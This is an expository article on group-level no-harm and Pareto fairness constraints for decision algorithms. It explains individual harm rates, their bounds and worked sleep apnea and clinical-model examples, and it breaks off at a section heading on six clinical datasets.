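# Group-level no-harm and Pareto constraints in algorithmic decision-making

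## What a group guarantee promises and what individual harm is

A group-level no-harm constraint requires that a new rule for making decisions about people leave every named group, such as women or people over 60, at least as well off on average as a default rule would. These rules are mostly algorithms, such as a model that reads medical images, a score used to decide who gets a loan, or a formula used to choose which unemployed people see a counsellor. Researchers who write such constraints draw on the maxim "first, do no harm" from medical ethics and the Pareto improvement from welfare economics, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Both ideas were originally about individuals, but a group-level constraint applies them to averages, and a group's average can rise while many of its members become worse off.

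### The default, the groups and the promise

A policy is any rule that turns facts about a person into a decision. The default policy is the baseline for judging a new policy, and it differs from field to field. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, would compare a medicine with a placebo, but a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, study diagnosis from medical images. Their default is a pooled model, a single model trained on everyone's data without group membership.

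Whether a policy passes a no-harm constraint can depend on the default it is compared with. If 50 patients in 100 recover untreated, 75 recover on the current drug and 70 on a new one, the new drug passes when the default is no treatment and fails when the default is the current drug. The constraint also does not test whether the default was fair. If the default serves a group badly, a new policy that serves the group equally badly still passes.

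The constraint also protects only the groups that someone has chosen to list. Among 100 women, suppose half are over 60, and 25 in each half get good outcomes under the default. A new policy raises that number to 35 in the younger half and lowers it to 20 in the older half. Women as a group satisfy the constraint because their total rises from 50 to 55, but older women are worse off, and the constraint won't detect this unless "women over 60" is on the list. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, guard against this by applying their guarantee to the smallest groups that the recorded attributes can define. This requires enough data on each small group to check the guarantee.

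To state the constraint exactly, statisticians use potential outcomes: the outcomes one person would have under each possible decision. For a patient whom a doctor may or may not treat, Y(1) stands for the outcome with treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Only one of the two ever comes to light, because the doctor either treats or does not. A policy picks one decision for each person, so each person also has an outcome under the new policy, Y(new), and an outcome under the default, Y(default). Let higher values be better, let E stand for an average and let g stand for a group. The constraint is then

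E[Y(new) | g] ≥ E[Y(default) | g] for every group g.

The same inequality appears in different forms across literatures. Tan and colleagues use loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, and require that no group's expected loss exceed its loss under the pooled model. Ustun and colleagues call their version rationality, which requires each group's assigned model to be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model.

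A new policy that meets the no-harm constraint for every group and does strictly better for at least one is a Pareto improvement on the default, applied to groups instead of the individuals economists would compare. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when every available alternative that is better for one group is worse for another, and such a policy can still break the no-harm constraint. Suppose the default gives two groups 60 good outcomes each, and the only alternatives give them 64 and 61, or 75 and 55. Both alternatives are Pareto-optimal, but the second leaves one group with 5 fewer good outcomes than the default.

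The difference is easy to miss because the maxim "first do no harm" is used for both. *Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) invokes it for a method that finds the Pareto-optimal policies and then picks the fairest of them. The method is meant to avoid levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In the paper's simplest example, a planner who cares only about closing the gap between two groups can close it completely by treating nobody. Restricting the choice to Pareto-optimal policies rules that out, but it does not by itself ensure that each group does at least as well as under the default.

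*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021) claims a Pareto improvement for legally protected classes but makes "no formal claims" about individuals. Its tool forecasts, at a first court hearing, whether a person will later be arrested for a violent crime. The designers train the model only on White defendants, then replace each Black defendant's record with a comparable one from the White population before scoring it. White defendants' forecasts stay the same, and Black defendants as a class may get better ones. The paper compares this to the American law against sex discrimination in education, under which women as a class gained college sports teams, but the direct benefits went largely to the few who became varsity athletes.

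### Harm to one person

Individual counterfactual harm occurs when a person's outcome under the new policy is worse than it would have been under the default. Richens and colleagues take the idea from the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that other definitions of harm have also been proposed for guiding decisions.

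The harm rate is the share of a population or group that suffers such harm. When outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0), it is the probability that Y(default) = 1 and Y(new) = 0. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, use this definition with "no treatment" as the default. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the same quantity the fraction negatively affected and defines it for a change from any policy to any other. A person who gets the same decision under both policies has the same outcome under both, so only people whose decision changes can be harmed.

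An example from Richens and colleagues shows why anyone would want this quantity in addition to the average. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in all. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, so the two would look equal in a trial that recorded only survival. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its harm rate is 10%, while the first treatment's is zero. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors systematically prefer the first.

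### Gainers minus losers

When an outcome is either good or bad, every member of a group belongs to one of four types, and the shares of these types determine both the average and the harm rate. Some members (share a) do well under either policy, and others do badly under either. Gainers (share b) do badly under the default and well under the new policy. Losers (share h) do well under the default and badly under the new policy, so h is the group's harm rate.

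Write p0 for the group's success rate under the default and p1 for its success rate under the new policy. The people who succeed under the default are those who always do well plus the losers, so p0 = a + h. The people who succeed under the new policy are those who always do well plus the gainers, so p1 = a + b. Subtracting one from the other removes a:

p1 − p0 = b − h.

A group's average gain equals the share who benefit minus the share who lose. Sarvet and Stensrud credit the result to the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, who published it in 1986. In the example of the two treatments, both raise survival by 30 percentage points. One saves 30% of patients and kills none, while the other saves 40% and kills 10%.

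The no-harm constraint requires p1 − p0 to be at least zero in each group. By the identity, this is the same as requiring b to be at least h. The constraint therefore guarantees that each group has at least as many gainers as losers, but it does not otherwise limit the number of losers.

Ustun and colleagues say that under their guarantee, the majority of each group would prefer its assigned model. But when members are counted after the outcomes are known, the identity implies only that, among those for whom exactly one of the two models is right, at least half do better with the assigned one. For the rest of the group, which may be nearly all of it, the two models do equally well.

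When outcomes come in degrees, such as days of illness or income, a group can pass the constraint even if more of its members are harmed than helped. Richens and colleagues prove a general form of the identity, in which the average gain equals expected benefit minus expected harm, each weighted by its size. If one person gains 100 days of health and 99 people lose a day each, the average gain is positive, so the group passes even though 99 of its 100 members are worse off.

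Suppose again that each outcome is either good or bad, and that in a group of 100 people, good outcomes rise from 50 under the default to 55 under the new policy. The table shows three of the many ways this net gain of five could arise.

| Type of member | Fewest losers | In between | Most losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gainers (bad, then good) | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Losers (good, then bad) | 0 | 20 | 45 |
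| Good under either policy | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Bad under either policy | 45 | 25 | 0 |

Every column adds up to 100 people, with 50 good outcomes under the default and 55 under the new policy. In the column with the fewest losers, the policy helps 5 people and harms nobody. In the column with the most, it changes the outcomes of 95 people, and the 45 it harms would have been right to object.

### How many losers two success rates allow

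The table's extremes come from a general rule. Losers all succeed under the default, so h cannot exceed p0. They all fail under the new policy, so h cannot exceed 1 − p1 either. In the other direction, h cannot fall below zero, and neither can the share of gainers, which by the identity is p1 − p0 + h; so h must be at least p0 − p1. Together:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

Every value in between is possible too. For the group that went from 50 to 55, the range runs from 0 to 0.45.

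Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, trace the inequalities behind this to George Boole in 1854 and to later work by Wassily Hoeffding and Maurice Fréchet. Gadbury et al. (2004), in *Individual Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes*, applied such limits to clinical trials. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits them with first deriving the range for a trial that records only patients' treatment and outcome. Recording more about each patient can narrow that range. Statisticians use the term partial identification when data can only confine a quantity to a range, however much is collected.

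For a group that passes the constraint, p1 is at least p0 and the lower end of the range is always zero, so it is always possible that nobody lost. The upper end can be as high as one half but no higher, because there must be at least as many gainers as losers and the two together cannot exceed the whole group. It reaches one half only when both success rates are 50%. Kallus describes that case with a website that tests a new design, where half of users click on the old version and half on the new. The change may have affected no one, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and lost every user who would have. If each user's response to one version were independent of their response to the other, a quarter of all users would be losers, with an average effect of exactly zero.

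A positive average effect does not rule out harm to individuals. Jin and Egami consider an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A decision-maker who looks at the average would treat everyone. If each outcome is either good or bad, treatment raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and 40% is the highest harm rate consistent with those two success rates.

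The share of people a policy can harm while still raising the group's average depends heavily on the success rates. If a policy raises survival from 95% to 96%, it can harm at most 4% of the group, because only 4% die under the new policy. If it raises a success rate from 5% to 10%, it can harm at most 5%, because only 5% succeeded under the old policy. The constraint limits individual harm least when success rates are near 50%.

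### Why experiments do not identify the losers

A randomised experiment randomly assigns one part of a group to the new policy and the other to the default. The success rates in the two parts estimate p1 and p0 respectively. Both are interventional quantities, meaning that an ideal experiment can measure them, and they are enough to check the constraint. But because no person is in both parts, the experiment can estimate only the totals of the table of outcomes under the two policies, not its inner cells. A larger experiment only makes the totals more precise.

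De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, illustrates the problem with pairs of causal models. In an invented trial, patients receive different doses of a drug, and health at each dose follows a bell curve around a known average. Raising the dose from 4 to 6 raises average health by about 1.9 units. In one model, every patient keeps the same rank at both doses, so each gains that same amount. In the other, the ranks reverse, so the patients who do best on the low dose do worst on the high one, and the increase leaves about 17% of patients worse off. Alice, a patient who took dose 4 and scored 5, would have scored about 6.9 on dose 6 in the first model and about 12.6 in the second. Both models predict the same result for every experiment on the dose, so no such experiment can show which is correct.

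For yes-or-no outcomes, *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) shows that once both success rates are known, the remaining possible causal models differ in a single free parameter. This parameter amounts to the share of people who do badly under either policy. In the 50-to-55 group, that share can be anything from 0 to 45%, and the people harmed by the new policy are the rest of the 45% who do badly under it. An analyst can fix the share by assumption, commonly monotonicity, which holds that a treatment never helps some people and harms others. If the average effect is positive, monotonicity sets the harm rate to zero. That may be reasonable for some treatments, but the two success rates cannot confirm it.

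Some statisticians would leave such questions alone. De Lara reports that Philip Dawid, in 2000, called claims of this kind "metaphysical" and wanted to limit causal analysis to what experiments can test. De Lara replies that concepts like harm and individual fairness depend on these claims, so analysts should state their assumptions openly. For group guarantees, a more modest option is to report the range, which requires no assumption about how outcomes pair up and shows how much remains uncertain.

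However, the range shrinks to a single value when one of the two outcomes is certain. For example, if a disease kills everyone who goes untreated, p0 is zero and treatment cannot harm anyone. Kallus proves that, wherever two policies decide differently, the harm rate is fixed only if people with the same recorded characteristics all have the same outcome under at least one of the decisions.

A small experiment can also give a little information about its participants beyond its two rates. Christy and Kowalski imagine a doctor who has six patients who smoke and offers three of them, chosen at random, money to quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the three without an offer. Suppose the same rates hold for all six, so that four would quit with the offer and two without it. The offer could then put zero, one or two patients off quitting. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose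 three patients from six. The observed result comes up in 8 of them if the offer puts nobody off, in 6 if it puts off one patient and in 12 if it puts off two. The result is therefore most likely if the offer harms two patients, even though it works on average. Christy and Kowalski themselves call such evidence weak, and the difference between 12 in 20 and 8 in 20 does not decide much.

All of this treats a person's two outcomes as fixed. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show where that misleads. Suppose a player must face a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. If each player's fate with each gun is already fixed, and the two fates are independent, then 5 players in 42 would survive the old gun and die by the new one, a harm rate of 12% for a switch that lowers everyone's risk. The numbers are the same for two snakebite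 antidotes that each fail in people with a different genetic condition, but there a person's genes determine whether the switch harms them. Gelman and Mikhaeil would treat the outcome as random for the guns, so that switching harms nobody, and as fixed for the antidotes. A harm rate is therefore most meaningful when people's traits, rather than chance, determine who is harmed.

For predictions, unlike treatments, both results for the same case can be observed. A model's prediction does not change whether a tumour is malignant, so a tester can run the old and new models on the same labelled image and compare the results. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines negative flips as cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the negative flip rate as their share of all cases. This is a harm rate for which each harmed case can be identified. *Mitigating Negative Flips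 via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that an updated model may do better on average and still disrupt the systems that rely on it through such flips. However, the negative flip rate counts only wrong predictions. Whether a wrong diagnosis leaves a patient worse off depends on the treatment that follows, and the patient's outcome under the alternative treatment cannot be observed.

Three questions therefore apply to any policy that comes with a group guarantee. What is the default? What does the guarantee promise, and to which groups? Can anyone count the people the policy makes worse off, or at least bound their number? Counting them requires labelled cases on which both the policy and the default can be run, while a bound requires only the success rate of each in every group. Neither is possible without recorded outcomes or labels.

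## Sleep apnea diagnosis with a separate model for each group

People with obstructive sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing while they sleep. A model can estimate from a person's age, weight and medical history whether they have the condition. In 2019 Ustun and colleagues used data on sleep apnea, among other problems, to test a method that gives different groups different models. The method aims to give no group a less accurate model than the default, which is a pooled model. A tester can also count the individuals who are worse off after the switch.

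### From envy-free shares to group models

The idea that a division of goods is fair when no person would rather have another person's share comes from economics. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, traces it to a 1967 work by Foley. Each person judges all the shares by their own preferences, so nobody has to compare one person's happiness with another's. The condition applies to individuals, so a division fails it if even one person envies another.

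Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, applied the idea to groups. They were looking for an alternative to parity, which requires a model to give favourable decisions, such as loans, to an equal share of each group. Parity can make a model much less accurate, and sometimes it amounts to levelling down. Write benefit(g, k) for the share of group g that would get a favourable decision from the model made for group k. Their first condition, preferred treatment, is

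benefit(g, g) ≥ benefit(g, k) for all groups g and k.

Their second condition, preferred impact, requires every group to get at least as many favourable decisions as it would under a parity model. This is a group-level no-harm constraint with the parity model as its default.

A test on 20,000 synthetic cases compared the two conditions. Separate models without any fairness condition were right 87% of the time, but gave favourable decisions to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. A parity model was right only 57% of the time. Preferred impact raised accuracy to 76%, but one group would have received favourable decisions in 96% of cases under the other group's model, compared with 86% under its own. Preferred treatment kept accuracy at 87% and gave favourable decisions to 20% of one group and 84% of the other. This condition compares two models on the same group, so a group can be free of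 envy and still get far fewer favourable decisions than another group.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that some individuals may not want what is best for their group, and left individual preferences to future work. In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) would instead require envy-freeness, meaning that no individual prefers anyone else's outcome. They consider the group version "fundamentally different" and object that group conditions can permit results plainly unfair to individuals. Envy-freeness is feasible for advertisements, since people want to see different ones, but nearly impossible for a diagnosis, because a healthy person whom a model labels as ill would prefer the label that other healthy people got. The model could avoid envy only by making no mistakes or by giving everyone the same label.

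The individual version can also need far more data. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the form of the model is unrestricted, even a sample of 4^q/2 people can be too small when there are q features. The sleep apnea data has 28 features, which makes 4^q/2 about 36 quadrillion people. A much smaller sample is enough if the model comes from a suitably limited family.

The case for separate models comes from *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's simplest example, one feature predicts the answer perfectly in both groups, but a high value means "yes" in the majority and "no" in the minority. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Since it has only one weight for this feature, it cannot do better than a coin toss on both groups at once, even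 if group membership is an extra input. A separate linear model for each group would make no errors.

A drawback of separate models is that each one learns from fewer people. To compensate, Dwork and colleagues also train each group's model on the other groups' data, with less weight. They tested this approach on dozens of public datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of a sensitive one such as sex. Without the other groups' data, separate models did significantly worse on a number of datasets than a single model that had the feature as an input. They also warn that some jurisdictions forbid separate models for decisions such as hiring, and that it is unclear how finely to divide people into intersectional groups.

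### Rationality and envy-freeness for a diagnosis

Ustun and colleagues combined separate models with group preferences, but replaced favourable decisions with accuracy. A loan applicant wants to hear "yes", whereas a patient wants the correct diagnosis. Write err(g, k) for the error rate on group g of the model made for group k, and err(g, pooled) for the pooled model's error rate on group g. The two guarantees are:

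- Rationality: err(g, g) ≤ err(g, pooled) for every group g.
- Envy-freeness: err(g, g) ≤ err(g, k) for all groups g and k.

These are error rates on the whole population the groups come from, including future patients, so a good result on the training data does not establish either guarantee. Ustun and colleagues connect rationality with the medical duty to do no harm, and envy-freeness with the duty to do the best for each patient. The guarantees also give people a reason to report their group honestly, because a group gains nothing on average by withholding its membership if the model is rational, or by claiming to be another group if the model is envy-free.

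Ustun and colleagues illustrate the case for separate models with two groups of about 600 people each. The data contain two yes-or-no features. The table shows how many people with each of the four combinations of these features are positive, meaning they have the condition to be predicted, and how many are negative.

| Combination of features | Group A (positive / negative) | Group B (positive / negative) | Both groups together |
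|---|---|---|---|
| Both "no" | 50 / 101 | 100 / 50 | 150 / 151 |
| Each of the other three | 101 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 151 / 150 |

The best model for group A predicts the more common label in each row, so it is wrong about 50 people in every 151, or 33%. The best model for group B makes the opposite predictions and is also wrong 33% of the time. A pooled model has to choose one label for everyone with the same features. Group A has one more person in the larger cell of each row, so the pooled model makes the same predictions as group A's model. It is wrong about 33% of group A and 67% of group B.

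If a parity condition required the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups, the model would have to follow group A for two combinations and group B for the other two, and it would err on 50% of each group. Compared with the ordinary pooled model, accuracy would rise by 17 percentage points for group B and fall by 17 for group A. Separate models raise group B's accuracy by 33 points without lowering group A's. Ustun and colleagues still consider parity appropriate for some decisions, such as hiring and sentencing, where treating groups differently may be wrongful discrimination.

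### Growing and pruning a tree of groups

If data were unlimited, training the best model for each group would automatically satisfy both guarantees. With limited data, a small group's model may fit noise in its few training cases and do worse on new patients than the pooled model. The method therefore has to determine which groups get their own models and which share one.

The algorithm starts with the pooled model for everyone and builds a tree by splitting people by attributes such as sex and age. At each step, it tries splitting each branch by each attribute not yet used there, and trains a separate model for each value of the attribute if every resulting group has enough data. Some branches may be split further than others. For example, young men and old men may get separate models while all women share one. The guarantees still apply to the smallest groups that the attributes define,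 so young women and old women must each do at least as well as under the pooled model.

The algorithm chooses among the possible splits with a score, which is an upper limit on the probability that the tree violates either guarantee. Each comparison between a group's assigned model and an alternative adds

4 × exp(−n × gap² / 2),

where n is the number of people in the group and gap is the difference in error rates on the training data. For a group of 1,000 people, a gap of 10 percentage points adds 0.027. A gap of 3 points adds 2.55, which is useless as a limit on a probability because no probability exceeds 1. The score can still rank the splits, and the algorithm picks the one with the lowest score. It saves the tree after every step as a candidate.

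The score relies on each group's model being the best one for that group's training data. Most training methods minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because the number itself is hard to minimise directly. Ustun and colleagues show that one such method, from Zafar and colleagues, can break the guarantees even on its training data. They instead use integer programming, an exact search technique, to find the linear models with the fewest errors. Each group's model then makes no more errors on that group's training data than the pooled model or any other group's model does.

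The algorithm then checks each candidate tree on data that it did not use to grow the tree. For each group, it uses a McNemar test to compare the assigned model with the pooled model and with every other model in the tree. The test considers only the people for whom exactly one of the two models is right. It counts how many of them each model gets right and calculates how likely a split this uneven would be if the models were equally accurate. The algorithm drops a tree if any test finds a significant violation. From the remaining trees, it picks the one with the lowest error rate for its worst-served group.

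These tests assume that a tree meets its guarantees until the data show otherwise. A tree with 9 models for 12 groups, as in the income data experiment, needs 108 tests. To avoid false alarms, Ustun and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At an overall level of 10%, a test finds a violation only if its p-value is below about 0.09%. It would not find one even if a group's assigned model misclassified ten people whom the pooled model classified correctly and corrected none of the pooled model's errors. Ustun and colleagues call their approach optimistic and mention the opposite approach, which gives a group its own model only if there is enough evidence that this helps. That would suit a strict no-harm constraint better, although small groups would then rarely get their own models.

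Their Theorem 2 gives a number of people per group that is enough for both guarantees to hold with high probability:

n ≥ (64 ln M + 4 ln(2G²/δ)) / ε².

Here M is the number of models the algorithm could choose from, G is the number of groups and δ is the accepted probability of failure. ε is the smallest advantage that the group's own model has over the pooled model or any other group's model on the training data, and it must be above zero. Suppose there are 6 groups, 1,000 possible models, a 5% chance of failure and a smallest advantage of 10 percentage points. Each group then needs about 47,000 people, and halving the advantage quadruples that number. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may also be safe. Few clinical datasets are large enough to meet it, so it is of little use for certifying a clinical model.

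### Results on five datasets

Ustun and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and compared it with five other set-ups, including separate logistic regressions, the method of Zafar and colleagues, and a version of their own tree that used logistic regression. They used a quarter of each dataset as test data. In the table, a violation is a McNemar test result against either guarantee that is significant at the 10% level. The largest gain is the improvement over the pooled model, in percentage points, for the group that improved most.

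| Prediction | People | Groups | Models assigned | Largest gain | Violations | Violations in the other set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49,440 | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Violent rearrest | 10,960 | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The main method was the only one with no detected violation on any dataset. None of the methods had a violation on the sleep apnea data, so that dataset does not distinguish them in this respect. The gain of 30.8 points for one group stands out, since the next best set-up reached 13.7. But some of that gain may be luck, because it is the largest of six such differences and the test data contained only about 750 people, or about 125 per group on average.

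Avoiding violations sometimes came with smaller gains. On the rearrest data, the group that improved most gained only 2.2 points, compared with 7.7 to 11.5 in the other set-ups, two of which also had no violations. Neither guarantee limits the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups, which the method widened by 1.9 points on the income data and narrowed by 6.8 on the sleep apnea data.

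This 2019 result covered linear models and tabular data with at most 28 features. It showed that a designer could use group membership and check that no group was worse off as a result. Some ordinary clinical models that take race as an input would fail this check. Separate models are harder to use with medical images, which have far more features.

### Who the majority is

The claim by Ustun and colleagues that the majority of each group prefers its assigned model may rest on only a few people. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and errors fall from 330 under the pooled model to 300 under the assigned one, so the rationality condition holds for the group. Here is one way that drop in errors could happen.

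| | Assigned model right | Assigned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model right | 520 | 150 | 670 |
| Pooled model wrong | 180 | 150 | 330 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The assigned model corrects the pooled model's prediction for 180 people, makes a correct prediction wrong for 150, and changes nothing for the other 670. Judged by their own results, 18% of the group have a reason to prefer the assigned model and 15% have a reason to prefer the pooled one. The people who gained are a majority only among the 330 whose prediction changed, where they make up 55%.

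If people count as preferring a model whenever it does at least as well for them as the alternative, 850 people prefer the assigned model and 820 prefer the pooled model. Both majorities include the 670 people who are unaffected.

The claim makes more sense if people choose before they know their results. A member who knows only their group faces a 33% chance of error with the pooled model and a 30% chance with the assigned one. If members want only a correct prediction, they should all choose the assigned model. On this reading, the guarantee implies unanimous support, which is more than Ustun and colleagues claim.

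That unanimity can disappear once people know more about themselves. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 have asthma, and the new model raises errors among them from 60 to 80 while lowering errors among the other 800 from 270 to 220. The total still falls from 330 to 300. But patients who know they have asthma face a 40% chance of error instead of 30%, so they would choose the pooled model before any test. If asthma is not one of the attributes that define the groups, neither guarantee protects these patients.

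Both ways of counting also weight all errors equally. Suppose the pooled model's 330 errors are 130 missed cases of apnea and 200 false alarms, and the assigned model's 300 errors are 180 missed cases and 120 false alarms. The assigned model satisfies rationality but misses 50 more cases. Patients who fear an untreated illness more than an unnecessary test could reasonably prefer the pooled model. A designer could give missed cases more weight, but the guarantee to each group would then apply to weighted error instead of accuracy.

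### Counting the people harmed

The success rates of 67% and 70% alone would show only that the change harmed between 0 and 300 people in the group. But the 150 people in the example are negative flips, and a tester can count them by checking both models' predictions for each patient against that patient's diagnosis, which does not depend on either prediction.

Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' perspectives on machine learning for obstructive sleep apnoea detection* explained that a patient's symptoms can raise a suspicion of sleep apnea, but only a sleep study can confirm it. *Enhancing Obstructive Sleep Apnea Diagnosis With Screening Through Disease Phenotypes* (Ferreira-Santos and Rodrigues, 2021) cites American guidelines that allow prediction algorithms, but not as a replacement for polysomnography, a study that records a patient's sleep in detail. Doctors would still want the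 study because predictions can be wrong. According to *A Survey on Recent Advances in Machine Learning Based Sleep Apnea Detection*, an earlier model by Ustun and other co-authors, based on medical history, detected 64.2% of the people with apnea and correctly cleared 77% of those without it.

The McNemar tests in the 2019 method require the number of people harmed in each group, meaning those who lose a correct prediction. The paper's main results report violations, gains and gaps between groups, but not these counts. Even in the group that gained 30.8 points, as many as 34.6% could have lost a correct prediction, if everyone's prediction switched between correct and incorrect under the new model. The actual share may be far smaller, and anyone with the models and the test data could calculate it.

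The count has two limits. First, it includes only people with a confirmed diagnosis. If a clinic uses the model to decide who gets a sleep study, it will never learn whether the people it turned away were ill. To keep the count reliable, it would have to send some of them for a study regardless of the prediction. Second, a wrong prediction does not necessarily harm someone's health. A false alarm may send a healthy person to a sleep laboratory for a night, while a missed case may leave someone untreated for years unless a doctor notices the symptoms and orders the study anyway.

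### Groups that an algorithm finds for itself

All of this requires recording the attributes that define the groups. Privacy rules may prevent that, and those attributes may not be the ones that matter most for accuracy. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, therefore let an algorithm find the groups. It trains a sorting model, which assigns each person to a group based on their other features, together with a separate prediction model for each group. Rationality and envy-freeness keep the same formulas but apply to the learned groups.

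The algorithm maximises the average accuracy advantage of each group's model over the pooled model and the other groups' models. In practice, it tends to put most people into one group, so Cai and colleagues add a penalty for unequal group sizes. Because the algorithm does not impose the guarantees as constraints, a large advantage for one group could offset a small loss in another. Someone still has to check afterwards that each group is at least as well off as under the pooled model.

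Cai and colleagues also report a measure for individuals, the "probability of fairness without harm". A person counts as unharmed if the assigned model does at least as well for them as the pooled model and every other group's model. This includes everyone the assigned model gets right and everyone all the models get wrong. With two learned groups, between 87% and 98% of people counted as unharmed on five datasets. Subtracting the assigned models' accuracy from this share gives the percentage of people for whom no model was right.

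| Dataset | Pooled model right | Assigned model right | All models wrong | Assigned model wrong, another right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.3% | 83.4% | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest | 63.8% | 65.7% | 21.3% | 13.0% |
| Violent rearrest | 81.4% | 81.9% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| German credit | 70.7% | 74.2% | 16.4% | 9.4% |
| Bank marketing | 88.9% | 90.2% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Accuracy rose on every dataset, by between 0.6 and 3.5 points. The last column shows the people who would have been better off with a different model. On the income data, they account for more than half of the assigned models' errors. Some of them would have been better off only with the other group's model, so the column is an upper limit on the share harmed compared with the pooled default. It is still more informative than a group average, and few papers on group guarantees report a similar figure.

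Learned groups did not always do better than groups defined by race or sex. When Cai and colleagues split people in the income data by race, 91.6% counted as unharmed, slightly more than the 90.7% with learned groups. On the German credit data, 90.6% counted as unharmed with learned groups, far more than the 78.9% with a split by sex.

Cai and colleagues also compare their method with the 2019 work on the three datasets the studies share. They find no violations with their method and some with every older set-up they include. But they leave out the main 2019 method, which also had no violations on those datasets. The tests were also not equally hard. With two learned groups, only four comparisons could reveal a violation in Cai and colleagues' method, whereas the 2019 tree for the income data had to pass 108, covering 12 demographic groups.

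More seriously, a guarantee for learned groups may not protect any demographic group. For example, an algorithm could divide 1,200 people into two learned groups, each with 500 men and 100 women, and errors could change as follows.

| | Learned group 1 | Learned group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 fewer | 30 fewer | 60 fewer |
| Women | 10 more | 10 more | 20 more |
| Everyone | 20 fewer | 20 fewer | 40 fewer |

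Both learned groups satisfy rationality, but the model makes 20 more errors on women than before, raising their error rate by 10 percentage points. The guarantee would extend to women only if each learned group were all women or all men. The gains of the all-women groups would then add up to a gain for women as a whole.

The groups learned from the rearrest data were more mixed. One had a noticeably higher share of non-white men under 45, and the other a higher share of non-white women between 25 and 45. Cai and colleagues prove that if the sorting model can reproduce a division by a sensitive attribute, the best learned division will score at least as well as that division on their average measure. But the algorithm can choose a different division with a higher score, and that choice could leave women or an ethnic minority worse off.

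Checking whether the method makes any demographic group worse off requires the attributes it was designed to work without. A hospital could ask a sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses to state their sex, age and ethnicity, run both models on their records, and fill in a McNemar table for each group. The method could still make its predictions without those attributes.

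## Race in clinical models for kidney injury and lung function

Many clinical models use one formula for all patients and include sex, age or race as an input. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) compared such models with a pooled ("generic") model. They found that the added inputs often made predictions worse for at least one group, although developers often assume that more information can only improve predictions. Since 2023, lung specialists have been removing race from the equations they use to interpret breathing tests. Whether Black patients gain or lose from this depends on whether the outcome is a disability payment, a job or an operation.

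### How an extra input can harm one group

In a small example from Suriyakumar and colleagues, a model predicts which of 101 people have a condition. Within each combination of sex and age band, either everyone has the condition or no one does.

| Group | People | True answer | Errors of the pooled model | Errors with sex and age added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | Negative | 0 | 24 |
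| Young men | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

The pooled model cannot distinguish the groups, so it predicts "negative" for everyone and misclassifies the 50 people who have the condition. Adding sex and age reduces the errors to 24, but all 24 are for young women, whom the pooled model always classified correctly.

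The errors come from the way the model combines the two inputs. It starts with a base score b, adds f for women and y for young people, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. To be right about the other three groups, it needs b to be below zero, and both b + f and b + y to be above zero. A young woman's score is

b + f + y = (b + f) + (b + y) − b,

which is then always above zero. The model has to get at least one of the four groups wrong, and it makes the fewest errors if that is the smallest group. A separate input for each combination, such as "young woman", would let it get everyone right.

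A hospital that checked errors by sex and by age separately would miss the problem. Errors fall from 25 to 24 among women and among young people, and from 25 to zero among men and among older people, but every young woman goes from a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

The same pattern can appear in real data. When Suriyakumar and colleagues added sex and age to a model of sleep apnea, its overall error rate on the training data fell from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. That is about three more errors among the 123 women and one more among the 49 men. The effect also appeared in the test data.

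### Six clinical datasets

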